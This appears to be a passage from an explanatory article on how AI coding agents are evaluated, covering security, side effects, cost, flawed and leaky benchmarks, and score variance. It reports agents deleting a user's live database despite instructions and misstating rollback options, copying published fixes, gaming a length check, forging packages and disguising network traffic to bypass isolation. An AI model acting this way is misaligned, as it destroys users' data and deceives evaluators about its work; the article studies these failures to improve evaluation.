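Style checks in CI may not catch code that is hard to maintain. In SWE-CI, 15 of the 20 models beat the human developers on Pylint, a tool that checks coding conventions, but all 20 did worse than the developers on a maintainability index that accounts for complexity.

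It is less clear that messy code hurts the agent's later work. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid wasteful patterns, erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of strictly solved checkpoints also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Tidier code might still help over years, or help human readers, but it didn't improve the agent's results within eight checkpoints.

Undetected mistakes have a clearer effect. Cuadron and Gupta built 280 chains of 20 requests each from the histories of 140 projects. When all the earlier work had passed its hidden tests, agents did nearly as well on their own code as on the developers' code. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, completed 95.9% of next requests on its own code and 96.5% on the developers' code. When three or more earlier requests had failed, its success rate fell to 78.1%, and that of Claude Opus 5 fell to 61.1%. Harder chains contain more failures,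 which explains some of the drop. But a request on a broken codebase also failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often than the same request on the developers' code.

Across all ten models, agents finished 51% of chains with every test passing. When they received outside notice that a request had failed and had one chance to repair it, they finished 59%. For an agent that works unattended, rerunning all earlier tests after each change therefore seems more urgent than enforcing code style.

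### Working code that an attacker can break

Functional tests mostly use a program as its author intended. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document importer that handles ordinary archives correctly but lets a specially crafted one write files outside its own directory.

Wu and colleagues began with 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code that had contained each flaw, and had agents write it again. Each vulnerability yields three tasks, in which the agent writes a function, a whole file or a large part of the project. The instructions describe what the code should do and never mention security. One hidden set of tests checks that the code works, and another launches the known attack against the running program. The vulnerable version has to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the repaired version has to pass both.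 Wu and colleagues also pasted the lines of the repair into the vulnerable code as comments and checked that it still failed, because some older tests only searched the source text and would have accepted a comment.

Six agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. The best of them on security, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both functional and secure on only 25.1% of tasks, so at least about two thirds of each agent's working solutions failed the security tests. The combined rate is more informative than a security score alone because a login page that rejected every user would resist most attacks but be useless.

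This doesn't mean that three quarters of all agent-written code is insecure, because Wu and colleagues picked features that human programmers had already got wrong and favoured those with complicated repairs in large codebases. The gap is smaller on BaxBench, a benchmark of web applications, where *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote code that was both correct and secure 61% of the time. The gap was wider in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which also used features with known vulnerabilities. The best agent in that study, which ran Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57% of tasks and code that was also secure for 11.8%.

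Incomplete instructions are arguably to blame for some of the failures. Wu and colleagues found that agents almost never guarded against weaknesses that depended on an unstated policy. For a login page, the policy might be how many wrong passwords lock an account. A company that always writes its policies into its requests could fairly include them in its tests. If employees will send the agent one-line requests, the tests should use one-line requests too.

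Warning the agent about security can also lower its functional score. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, hints about likely weaknesses made the code safer but lowered the functional pass rate by 7 points. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* shows one way this can happen. In one run, six tasks failed only after the model received security requirements, and in four of the six the new code was stricter than the task required. One application required passwords of at least eight characters, while the test tried to log in with `pass1`. A company can avoid this kind of false fail by using realistic passwords in its functional tests.

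### Damage outside the patch

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with the coding agent from Replit, which also hosts its users' software. The agent deleted the records in his live database after he had told it to make no more changes. It also told him, wrongly, that he could not roll the database back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable, and said the company had started separating development databases from live ones.

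Many evaluation harnesses would miss an accident like this. Wu and colleagues' harness copies only the files the agent was allowed to edit into a fresh container (an isolated environment for running software) and tests them there. *ICAE-Bench* (2026), in which agents build whole projects, also runs the delivered code in a fresh container. Starting afresh makes results repeatable and keeps the agent from tampering with the grader. But because only the agent's code is tested, an agent that had wiped a neighbouring database would still get full marks if that code passed.

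To detect unwanted side effects, evaluators have to include things the agent could damage and compare their condition before and after the trial. For a login task, they could set up a database of 500 invented customers, the application's settings, and a folder that belongs to another program. If the agent replaces the customer table with three accounts of its own, the login tests may still pass, because they create the accounts they need. A script that counts the rows would find 3 instead of 500. Counting rows won't reveal altered records, so the script should also compare checksums, which are short values computed from the data that change when the data does. Checksums also work for files, including those outside the repository, and the script can compare permissions and settings directly.

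Some changes an agent makes to its environment are harmless, such as new cache files and timestamps. Running the reference solution in the same environment shows which ones to expect, and the task's author can then list the changes the agent is allowed to make. FrontierCode's scope limits apply the same idea to the patch alone.

Comparing the environment before and after a run can't detect actions that leave it unchanged, such as deleting a database table and restoring it from a backup, emailing a customer, or sending a password to an outside server. To catch these, evaluators need logs of commands, database queries and network traffic, stored where the agent can't edit them. The environment also needs to give the agent realistic opportunities to do harm. If the agent never had a password for the customer database, evaluators can't tell from a clean result what it would do with one.

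### The cost of an accepted change

The price per attempt understates the cost of a solved task, because the company also pays for failed attempts. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) reports that an agent with a searchable index of the codebase solved 50.4% of tasks at $1.15 per attempt, or $2.30 per solved task. Without the index, an attempt cost almost the same, $1.19, but each solved task cost $2.84. An attempt with the index took 4.5 minutes on average, or about 9 minutes per solved task.

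"Solved" here means that the tests passed. The cost per accepted change also has to include human review:

$$\text{cost per accepted change} = \frac{\text{cost of an attempt} + r \times \text{cost of a review}}{p}$$

where $r$ is the share of attempts that people review and $p$ the share they accept. Suppose developers review only the patches that pass, spend $15 worth of time on each and accept half of them, roughly the proportion in METR's study. Then $r$ is 0.504, $p$ is 0.252, and an accepted change costs about $35, of which less than $5 goes to the agent. Halving the agent's price would save just over $2. If reviewers accepted three quarters of the passing patches instead of half, the cost would fall to about $23.

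The same calculation works for time. The company should count the reviewers' minutes separately from the agent's, since several agents can run overnight but a reviewer can read only one patch at a time. Neither figure includes the damage from bad changes that reviewers let through.

The cheaper setting may also produce worse code. Snorkel AI ran Claude Opus 5.5 on SlopCodeBench at two reasoning effort levels. At medium effort, it cost $0.99 per checkpoint and strictly solved 14.3% of them. At very high effort, it cost $4.17 and solved 12.8%, only three fewer checkpoints, but erosion was 0.495 instead of 0.700. Whether cleaner code is worth four times the price depends on how long a company will keep the program and who will maintain it.

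### One score or several

Combining these measures into one number can favour the wrong agent. *Claude Opus 4.7 sets new records* (Haynes, 2026) lists results from the security company Endor Labs. Claude Opus 4.6 in the Cursor harness scored 84.4% on function and 7.8% on security, while GPT-5.4 in Codex scored 62.6% and 17.3%. A plain average puts the Cursor agent ahead, 46% to 40%, although its security score was less than half as high.

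Rare failures are even easier to miss in an average. If one agent completes 90 of 100 tasks and damages nothing, while another completes 94 but deletes the customer accounts during one of the six it fails, the second agent scores four points higher. Giving a zero for the deletion, as FrontierCode does for a failed blocker, makes no difference, because the agent already had a zero for that task. The company would have to deduct more than four points to reverse the ranking, and it has no obvious way to decide how large the penalty should be.

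Headline scores also leave out less dramatic failures. In Cuadron and Gupta's tests, Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3 completed nearly the same share of chains (51.5% and 51.2%), but Fable 5 broke a working test in 40.5% of its attempts, compared with 30.1% for GLM-5.3. The message that told agents about failed requests raised every model's completion rate, but chains with a broken test also became 3 to 9 points more common.

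The best argument for combining results into a single score is that separate figures let a vendor advertise whichever one looks best and let a buyer justify a choice already made. Fixing the weights in advance prevents both. Weights make sense for things a company trades against each other, such as dollars and minutes. For deleted data, exploitable code and broken features, the company can instead set a limit on each before testing, reject any agent that exceeds one, and rank the rest by cost per accepted change.

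## How flawed tasks, leaked answers and weak graders distort a score

A pass rate, or a cost per accepted change, depends on a grader that is sometimes wrong. Let $s$ be the share of an agent's changes that are really good, $a$ the share of bad changes that the grader accepts (false passes), and $b$ the share of good changes that it rejects (false fails). The measured pass rate is then

$$\text{score} = s(1-b) + (1-s)a.$$

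Suppose an agent attempts 100 bug fixes and 60 of them are good. With $a = 0.20$ and $b = 0.10$, the grader accepts 54 of the good fixes and 8 of the 40 bad ones. The score is 62%, close to the true 60%, because the 8 bad fixes the grader accepts nearly offset the 6 good ones it rejects. But a company that merges whatever passes still loses those 6 good fixes and ships the 8 bad ones, which are 13% of what it merges.

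The same grader distorts the scores of weak and strong agents in opposite directions:

| True success rate | Measured pass rate | Bad changes among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 34% |
| 60% | 62% | 13% |
| 90% | 83% | 2% |

The weakest agent looks better than it is, the strongest looks worse, and a true gap of 60 points shrinks to 42.

The error rates also vary between agents. An agent that learned during training what the hidden tests require will have fewer false fails, and an agent that writes code merely to satisfy tests will have more false passes. Leaderboards don't show these rates, so someone has to review the tasks and patches to find them. Most published reviews of this kind cover SWE-bench and its successors.

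### Tests that reject good fixes

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the tasks were to blame for the remaining failures. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks.

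That is 82 tasks, or 16% of all 500. The true share could be higher, because nobody reviewed the other 362 tasks. But the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, since unfair tests are most likely in tasks that a good model keeps failing.

Most of the flawed tasks had tests that were too *narrow*, which means they required details specific to the human fix. One task is to resolve an issue in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, so that its diagrams show the types written in the code. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the human developer created but the issue doesn't mention. An agent that solves the problem with a different function name fails before the tests start.

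Other tests were too *wide*, because they checked for behavior the issue didn't mention. In a task from the mathematics library sympy, the developer had fixed three bugs in one pull request. The agent receives a description of only one, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the bug they had read about and failed the tests for the other two.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for unfair tests across all of SWE-bench Verified. They gave two language models the issue and the tests for each task, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. Both models answered no for 23% of the tasks. The pair seems fairly reliable on clear cases. Among tasks with a known answer, it caught 89% of the unfair ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. One flagged task is to stop a date field from crashing when somebody enters an enormous year. The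 test requires the field to return exactly `0-0-0`, but the issue doesn't specify a return value.

Aggarwal and Hu then had a language model loosen the disputed requirements, and reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the fix itself. Of these, 61% now passed. Some of them were still bad patches, because weakening any test lets more patches through. When they made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed patches passed.

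Unfair tests can do harm during training, before anyone runs a benchmark. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports an audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks, in which coding agents wrote alternative fixes and ran the tests on them. The audit concluded that 1,091 of the 2,265 tasks have tests that reject a valid fix. Training on such tasks may reward an agent for guessing what the test's author had in mind.

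### Answers in the training data

*Contamination* is the presence of test tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. AI companies train models on public code, including the projects behind SWE-bench, so some overlap is hard to avoid. OpenAI noticed it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't specify. The model's written reasoning correctly placed the parameter's introduction around Django 4.1. The model could have learned this from Django's release notes.

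To find out how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had access to the issue, the solution and the tests, and had 15 turns to draw out details. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each answer revealed. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in its questions.

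All three models could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the issue for some tasks. Gemini did this when given only a task's ID. GPT-5.2 saw a snippet from the description of a Django login problem and wrote out the fix, an early exit when the username or password is missing.

OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model remembered, and a model that can recite a fix when asked may not use it when working on the task. The 31 near-impossible tasks are better evidence that contamination raises scores. They account for 6.2 percentage points on the 500-task benchmark, although some of the solutions may have been lucky guesses. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites an older study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who tested models on two collections of short programming exercises. They found a gap of 32 to 62.5% between a model's performance on the problems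 most and least similar to its training data. Contamination may not explain the whole gap, because common problems may also be easier.

Remembering Django's release notes helps anyone who works on Django, but a company's private login code has no published release notes. The points a model gains from such memory are therefore weak evidence of how well it will do on that code. Private tasks avoid much of the problem.

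### How a score can exceed the share of sound tasks

In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks in several languages. When OpenAI questioned models about those tasks, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model reproduced a complete fix. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. By then the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

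For this audit, an automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Experienced software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. These figures leave out any broken tasks the filter missed.

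*SWE-Bench Pro V2* changed or retired 480 of the same 731 tasks, but according to the paper, 228 of those needed only a change to the grading files or a note about the environment. The other 252 make up 34% of the 731, about the same share as OpenAI's engineers found.

If 30% of tasks are broken, an agent that solves every sound task should score 70%. To reach 80.3%, it must also pass at least a third of the broken ones.

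This is possible because a "broken" task is one with an unreliable grade, which can be too high. Some of OpenAI's broken tasks have tests that cover too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix passes. The engineers judged this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the researchers with their agents did so in 4.1%. An agent that passed all of these tasks would gain 4 to 9 of the 10 extra points.

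Agents can still solve some tasks with overly strict tests. The 30 best public entries on SWE-bench Verified solved 31% of the tasks Aggarwal and Hu flagged, compared with 88% of the rest. An agent can guess the expected name from the conventions in the surrounding code, remember it from training, or look up the original fix. Readers can't tell from a high score which of these happened.

### Tests that accept bad fixes

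Auditors disagree about whether SWE-bench Pro's tests are more often too strict or too lenient. An independent audit of 100 random tasks, *swe bench pro is even worse*, found that lenient tests were the most common fault. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an address, so neither checks this case. In the V2 repair, unstated requirements (141 tasks) were far more common than insufficient tests (34). Aggarwal and Hu's method flags 35% of the benchmark as too strict, though they could measure how often it wrongly flags fair tasks only on SWE-bench Verified.

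In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured false passes by having an AI agent audit 4,487 patches that had passed the tests of five benchmarks. The agent broke each task's instructions into separate requirements, looked for any that the patch might violate, and wrote a test for each suspected violation. A test counted only if the reference solution passed it and the patch failed it. Another agent then checked, using only the instructions, that the task required the behavior being tested.

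By this standard, 34.4% of the passing patches violated their task's requirements. Counting these patches as failures lowered the success rate over 8,862 attempts from 50.6% to 33.2%. Some of the faults are easy to overlook. In one task, the agent had to let programs assign values to part of a list in reverse order. Its code worked when the new values came from a separate list, the only case the tests covered, but failed when a program assigned a list to itself in reverse.

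Most of the patches came from DeepSWE, where 43.5% failed the audit. The rate was 29.2% on SWE-bench Pro and 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, so the 34.4% average doesn't represent any one benchmark. DeepSWE's creators wrote its tests by hand to avoid the weaknesses of tests taken from old pull requests. Its tasks are longer, which leaves more requirements to miss.

Language models decided what the instructions required, so the count depends on how they treat ambiguous cases. Yao and colleagues also tried auditing only a few patches per task and reusing the resulting tests on all the others. This method rejected 1,863 patches, compared with 1,265 in the full audit of the same three benchmarks, and the full audit had also rejected fewer than half of those 1,863. The main reason was vague instructions.

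The corrected rates are also one-sided, because Yao and colleagues removed false passes without adding back false fails. Their audit lowered one SWE-bench Verified score from 80.5% to 74.4%. Aggarwal and Hu, who studied other agents and corrected only false fails, found that the best entries might deserve up to 7 to 12 more points. Applying both corrections would put the score somewhere between 74% and 86%. The uncorrected 80.5% is in the middle of that range, much like the 62% in the opening example, even though the grader makes many mistakes in both directions.

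Yao and colleagues used an existing method to strengthen tasks' tests before any agent had attempted them, and it caught only 9.9% of the patches that their full audit had rejected. A company that wants to know how many bad fixes its grader accepts should therefore examine fixes that have passed. Anthropic gives similar advice and doesn't take a score at face value until somebody has read some of the transcripts.

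### Shortcuts to a pass

Some false passes come from agents that look for the existing fix instead of solving the problem. If evaluators restore the old version of a repository carelessly, its history still contains the later fix, and the agent can display it with one command. An agent with internet access can also find the fix on the project's public page.

An agent can also pass a test without solving the underlying problem. Yao and colleagues describe a task in which new compressed data had to be smaller than an earlier copy. The agent cut off the end of the data to make it one byte shorter and left a comment in the code about forcing it to be smaller. The test compared only the lengths, so the shortened data passed, even though no program could have decompressed it.

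An agent could also tamper with the grading software. On the original SWE-bench Pro, the tests ran in the environment the agent had just used, so an agent could have scored full marks without touching the source code by replacing the test runner with a program that always printed a pass.

How often agents take shortcuts depends on the model and on what the environment allows. When the V2 team left the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs (5%), and in 25 of those it downloaded the task's own repository. Another, unnamed frontier model had copied the reference solution word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, so it could evidently have solved about two thirds without copying. The other 114 had added nearly 16 points to its score.

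*The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports on runs of a Qwen model in an environment where many of the known leaks had already been closed. The agent searched the repository's history in about a fifth of the runs, and these passed slightly less often than average, presumably because there was nothing left to find. It retrieved a published solution in only 4.32% of runs, but 72.34% of those passed, 12 points above the average. Some of that gap may exist because agents search for published solutions more often on well-known bugs that are easier anyway.

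Looking up an existing fix can be legitimate. If the empty-password bug were in a public login library, a sensible developer would check whether the maintainers had already fixed it. But lookups distort scores on a benchmark made of old bugs, because every task has an answer online, while fixes for a company's own bugs usually aren't online.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research organisation, ran into both kinds of leak when it began tracking scores on SWE-bench Pro. CAIS describes its fixes in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The evaluation harness moves the version history to a hidden folder, gives the agent a fresh repository with a single commit, and restores the history only for grading. It also blocks five GitHub addresses, but this leaves the rest of the internet open, including sites that host copies of the code. CAIS warns that more capable models may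 find other ways to game the test.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* is stricter and lets the agent reach only the service that runs its model. One Gemini model disguised a request for a software package as traffic to that service, and the environment blocked it. Some agents that could not download a package forged one instead. These runs passed in the agent's own environment but failed when the harness moved the patch to a clean copy of that environment.

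Strict isolation also makes a benchmark less realistic, and the scores don't reflect this. Developers let production agents read documentation and install packages, so a benchmark that blocks both tests agents under conditions they will rarely meet in use. Network access distorts scores much less on a company's own tasks, because nobody has published the fixes.

### Ordinary grading bugs

Flawed tasks and overly strict graders can make a score too low. CORE-Bench, a benchmark from researchers at Princeton, asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from the published code and data. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42.22% on its hardest level with the benchmark's own harness, according to the results page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. A researcher at Anthropic then reviewed the failures. The grader had rejected the answer 96.12 because the reference answer was 96.124991…,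 some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved randomness that made the exact result impossible to reproduce. After repairs, and with a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%.

It is unclear how much of this jump came from the grading. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the benchmark's maintainers attributed most of it to the new harness and mentioned only a few grading errors. Later results suggest that faulty tasks mattered more than the maintainers indicated. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested Opus 4.5 on a corrected version of the benchmark, where it scored 82.1% with the original harness and 89.7% with Claude Code, a difference of three tasks out of 39. The corrected version also replaces some of the tasks, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

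Nadgir and colleagues found errors in 15 of the original 45 tasks, including wrong reference answers and tasks that nobody could solve. They also found shortcuts in 20 tasks. Some repositories contained output from an earlier run, so an agent could read the answer without running the code. Weaker agents had never got far enough to expose most of these faults. The errors lowered scores and the shortcuts raised them, so neither 42% nor 95% was a reliable measure of the model's ability.

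An agent can lose points for doing what it was asked if the evaluation has a bug. Anthropic mentions METR tasks that told agents to reach a certain score, while the grader required them to exceed it. Claude models followed the instruction and failed, while models that ignored the stated goal did better. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost 44 runs because they had correctly updated a file that the hidden tests also had to change, and the old harness couldn't apply both edits.

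Bugs like these often show up in the results. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that a task is probably broken if a frontier model fails it in every one of many trials. A company can apply the rule to its own suite by sorting tasks by pass rate and checking the lowest first. This won't reveal tests that are too easy to pass, which are among the tasks with the highest pass rates.

### When the best agents all score alike

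A benchmark is *saturated* when the best agents pass nearly every task that can be passed, so further improvement barely changes their scores. False fails, where the grader rejects a correct change, lower the highest possible score. If a grader rejects 10% of correct changes, even a perfect agent scores about 90%.

Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) shows what saturation can hide. It compares seven models on two versions of Terminal-Bench, a set of jobs that agents carry out by typing commands, such as building an operating system from its source code:

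| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 91.4% | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 37.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 88.4% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 21.5% |
| SWE-1.7 | 81.5% | 7.6% |

Six of the models score within 5 points of each other on version 2.1 but are spread across almost 38 points on version 4. A buyer who saw only the older version might pick SWE-2 over GPT-6 Astra, even though GPT-6 Astra solves twice as many of the newer tasks. The newer version may also have faults. The earlier audits found broken tasks among the hardest ones, and some faults come to light only when agents become good enough to reach them, as happened with CORE-Bench.

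A saturated benchmark such as *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, where the best agent solves 99.4% of tasks, can still serve as a regression suite or a way to compare token use. Kimi K3 solved 97.5% of the tasks in one harness and 96.0% in another, but used twice as many tokens per solved task in the first.

High scores on a well-known benchmark may also mean that developers have tuned their agents to it. To check this for CORE-Bench, Nadgir and colleagues assembled 19 similar tasks, mostly from fields the original didn't cover. Twelve agents scored between 84% and 100% on these, so their skill was not limited to the original fields.

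### Audit trails and rankings

Ganhotra proposes that nobody publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. For each benchmark, the trail would report how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the maintainers did to counter leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. It would also give a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. He has in mind an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation, reorganises a team around the agent, and never learns that the benchmark's own creators have given up on it.

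Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published the findings of both audits without saying which tasks were flawed, so nobody else can calculate a score using only the sound tasks. AI companies put warnings about memorization in footnotes but still report the headline score. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* comes closer to the disclosure he wants. It labels the benchmark "Flawed", gives an earlier estimate that 5 to 10% of tasks have errors, and explains that its harness cuts off the network and deletes the later version history.

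Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its own Expert-SWE benchmark without disclosing what the tasks were or how they were checked.

The proposed public list of details that hidden tests require could backfire, because it would eventually end up in training data and newer models would then pass because they had trained on it. The V2 repair avoids this by putting such details in the instructions, where every agent can read them. When a test depended on how the human developer happened to write the code, the team dropped the task, since explaining the requirement would have given away the solution.

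Defenders of flawed benchmarks can reply that the scores still rank agents correctly. The formula supports them up to a point. It can be rewritten as

$$\text{score} = a + s(1-a-b),$$

so if every agent faces the same error rates, and $a$ and $b$ add up to less than 1, a better agent always has a higher expected score.

The rate at which tests wrongly reject patches varies somewhat between entries. When Aggarwal and Hu counted every patch that passed the loosened tests, 28 of the 30 best entries on SWE-bench Verified changed rank, some by as many as 10 places. But each entry gained between 33 and 60 tasks, so the gap between any two could change by at most 27 tasks, or 5.4 points. The correction could therefore reverse only leads smaller than that, which were never very informative.

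Shortcuts can distort a ranking more. The unnamed model that copied solutions from GitHub gained almost 16 points by doing so, more than the gap between the best and worst agents on *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. A ranking is therefore useful for choosing an agent if all the candidates ran under the same restrictions and their scores are far apart.

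## How reliable the agent is and how certain the score is

Chance affects a score even when every task is sound and every grader is accurate. Suppose a coding agent passes 75 of a company's 100 tasks. Some results will change on a second run, because the agent may fix a bug on one run and fail on the same bug the next. A different set of 100 tasks would also give a different score, because some would be easier and others harder. Adding tasks can give the company a better estimate of the agent's true average, but it doesn't make the agent more reliable, meaning more likely to succeed each time it repeats a task.

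An agent's results can vary widely from run to run even when its average score is fairly certain. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts late flights, and scored the results on flights the agents never saw. Three agents each ran 52 times with a small model and 52 times with a larger one from the same family. The larger model's average score was better by 7.1 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance), so its advantage was almost certainly real. But in comparisons of one run of each, the smaller model would have come out ahead 28% of the time.

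### Why identical runs differ

A language model chooses each token partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two harnesses on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst scores from ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at temperature zero, which should in theory make an agent repeat itself exactly. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests can change a token.

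A single different token can decide whether an agent passes a task. Two temperature-zero runs of the model Qwen3-32B on a Django task began with the same 93 tokens. Then one run searched only the file it predicted would contain the relevant code, put its new code in the wrong place, and failed. The other searched the whole directory and passed.

A lower temperature can also make an agent worse. The model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of model evaluations, advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores. A company should test at the setting it will use in production.

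### One success or success every time

*pass@1* is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all $k$ succeed. If every attempt at a task has the same chance $p$ of success, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k.$$

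Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. The chance of three successes in a row is $0.75^3$, or about 42%. The chance of at least one success in three attempts is about 98%.

Evaluators don't know $p$, so they estimate both measures from recorded trials. If the agent passed $c$ of $n$ trials of a task, the estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

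The symbol $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick $k$ trials out of $n$. Suppose the agent fixed the login bug in 7 of 10 trials. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten. In 35 of them, all three trials succeeded, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 29%. In one, all three failed, so pass@3 is 119/120, or 99%. Cubing the observed 70% would give 34% for pass^3. Cubing gives estimates that are too high on average, because it magnifies overestimates more than underestimates.

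For a whole suite, evaluators calculate these figures for each task and then average them. The suite's pass rate alone isn't enough to calculate them. On a suite of 100 tasks, an agent that passes each task three times out of four has a pass rate of 75%, and so does one that always passes 75 tasks and always fails the other 25. But pass^3 is 42% for the first agent and 75% for the second.

Real agents fall between these extremes. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' harnesses, the model Devstral-2 had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, pass@5 would have been 99% and pass^5 only 10%. In five attempts, it typically solved about half the tasks every time, about a quarter never, and the remaining quarter on some attempts but not others. A company that looks at which tasks fall into each group may find, for example, that its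 agent is reliable on web forms but inconsistent on database code.

pass@k suits an agent whose attempts go through a filter, such as tests or a reviewer, that keeps a good one. It assumes that the filter is perfect, though. Suppose 75% of attempts are good, and CI accepts all of those and a fifth of the bad ones. If the agent retries until CI accepts something, it will nearly always get there in the end, but about 6% of the accepted changes will be bad however many attempts it may make.

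Picking the attempt with the highest score can be worse than picking at random. Among 312 of Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's runs, ten produced programs that broke the task's rules on using data, including the seven highest-scoring programs. After they rejected the rule-breaking runs, keeping the best of three attempts reliably gave a better program than making a single attempt.

An agent that works unattended needs a high pass^k because nobody is there to catch and discard its failures. Suppose an agent updates an application's software libraries every week and merges the result itself. If it succeeds 95% of the time and each week's result is independent of the others, the chance of a year without a failure is 7%. With a 99% success rate, the chance is 59%.

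### What a time horizon measures

Longer jobs give an agent more opportunities to go wrong, and METR's time horizon summarises how success falls as tasks get longer. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of most tasks is the average time that skilled professionals took when they succeeded. METR runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. With $t$ for the length of a task, $h$ for the horizon and $\beta$ for how steeply success falls, the curve has the form

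$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

At $t=h$ the predicted success rate is 50%. METR also reports an 80% horizon, the length at which the curve passes through 80%.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. The paper also finds that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

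A 27-hour horizon means that the model is as likely to fail as to succeed at a task that would take a person 27 hours. A company therefore can't count on the model to work alone for that long. Agents are also usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. In Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which introduced the measure, 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. If that ratio still held, the model's 80% horizon would be about five and a half hours. Extending the curve implied by that ratio to 99% success would give about eight minutes.

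The eight-minute figure is an extrapolation, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The 80% figure is uncertain too. METR (2026) found that for recent models, fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raises the 80% horizon by up to 100%, so the true gap between the two horizons may be much smaller than a factor of five.

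Individual horizons also have wide margins of error. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few very long tasks. The trend is more certain. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times, the doubling time moved by less than 10%, although the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

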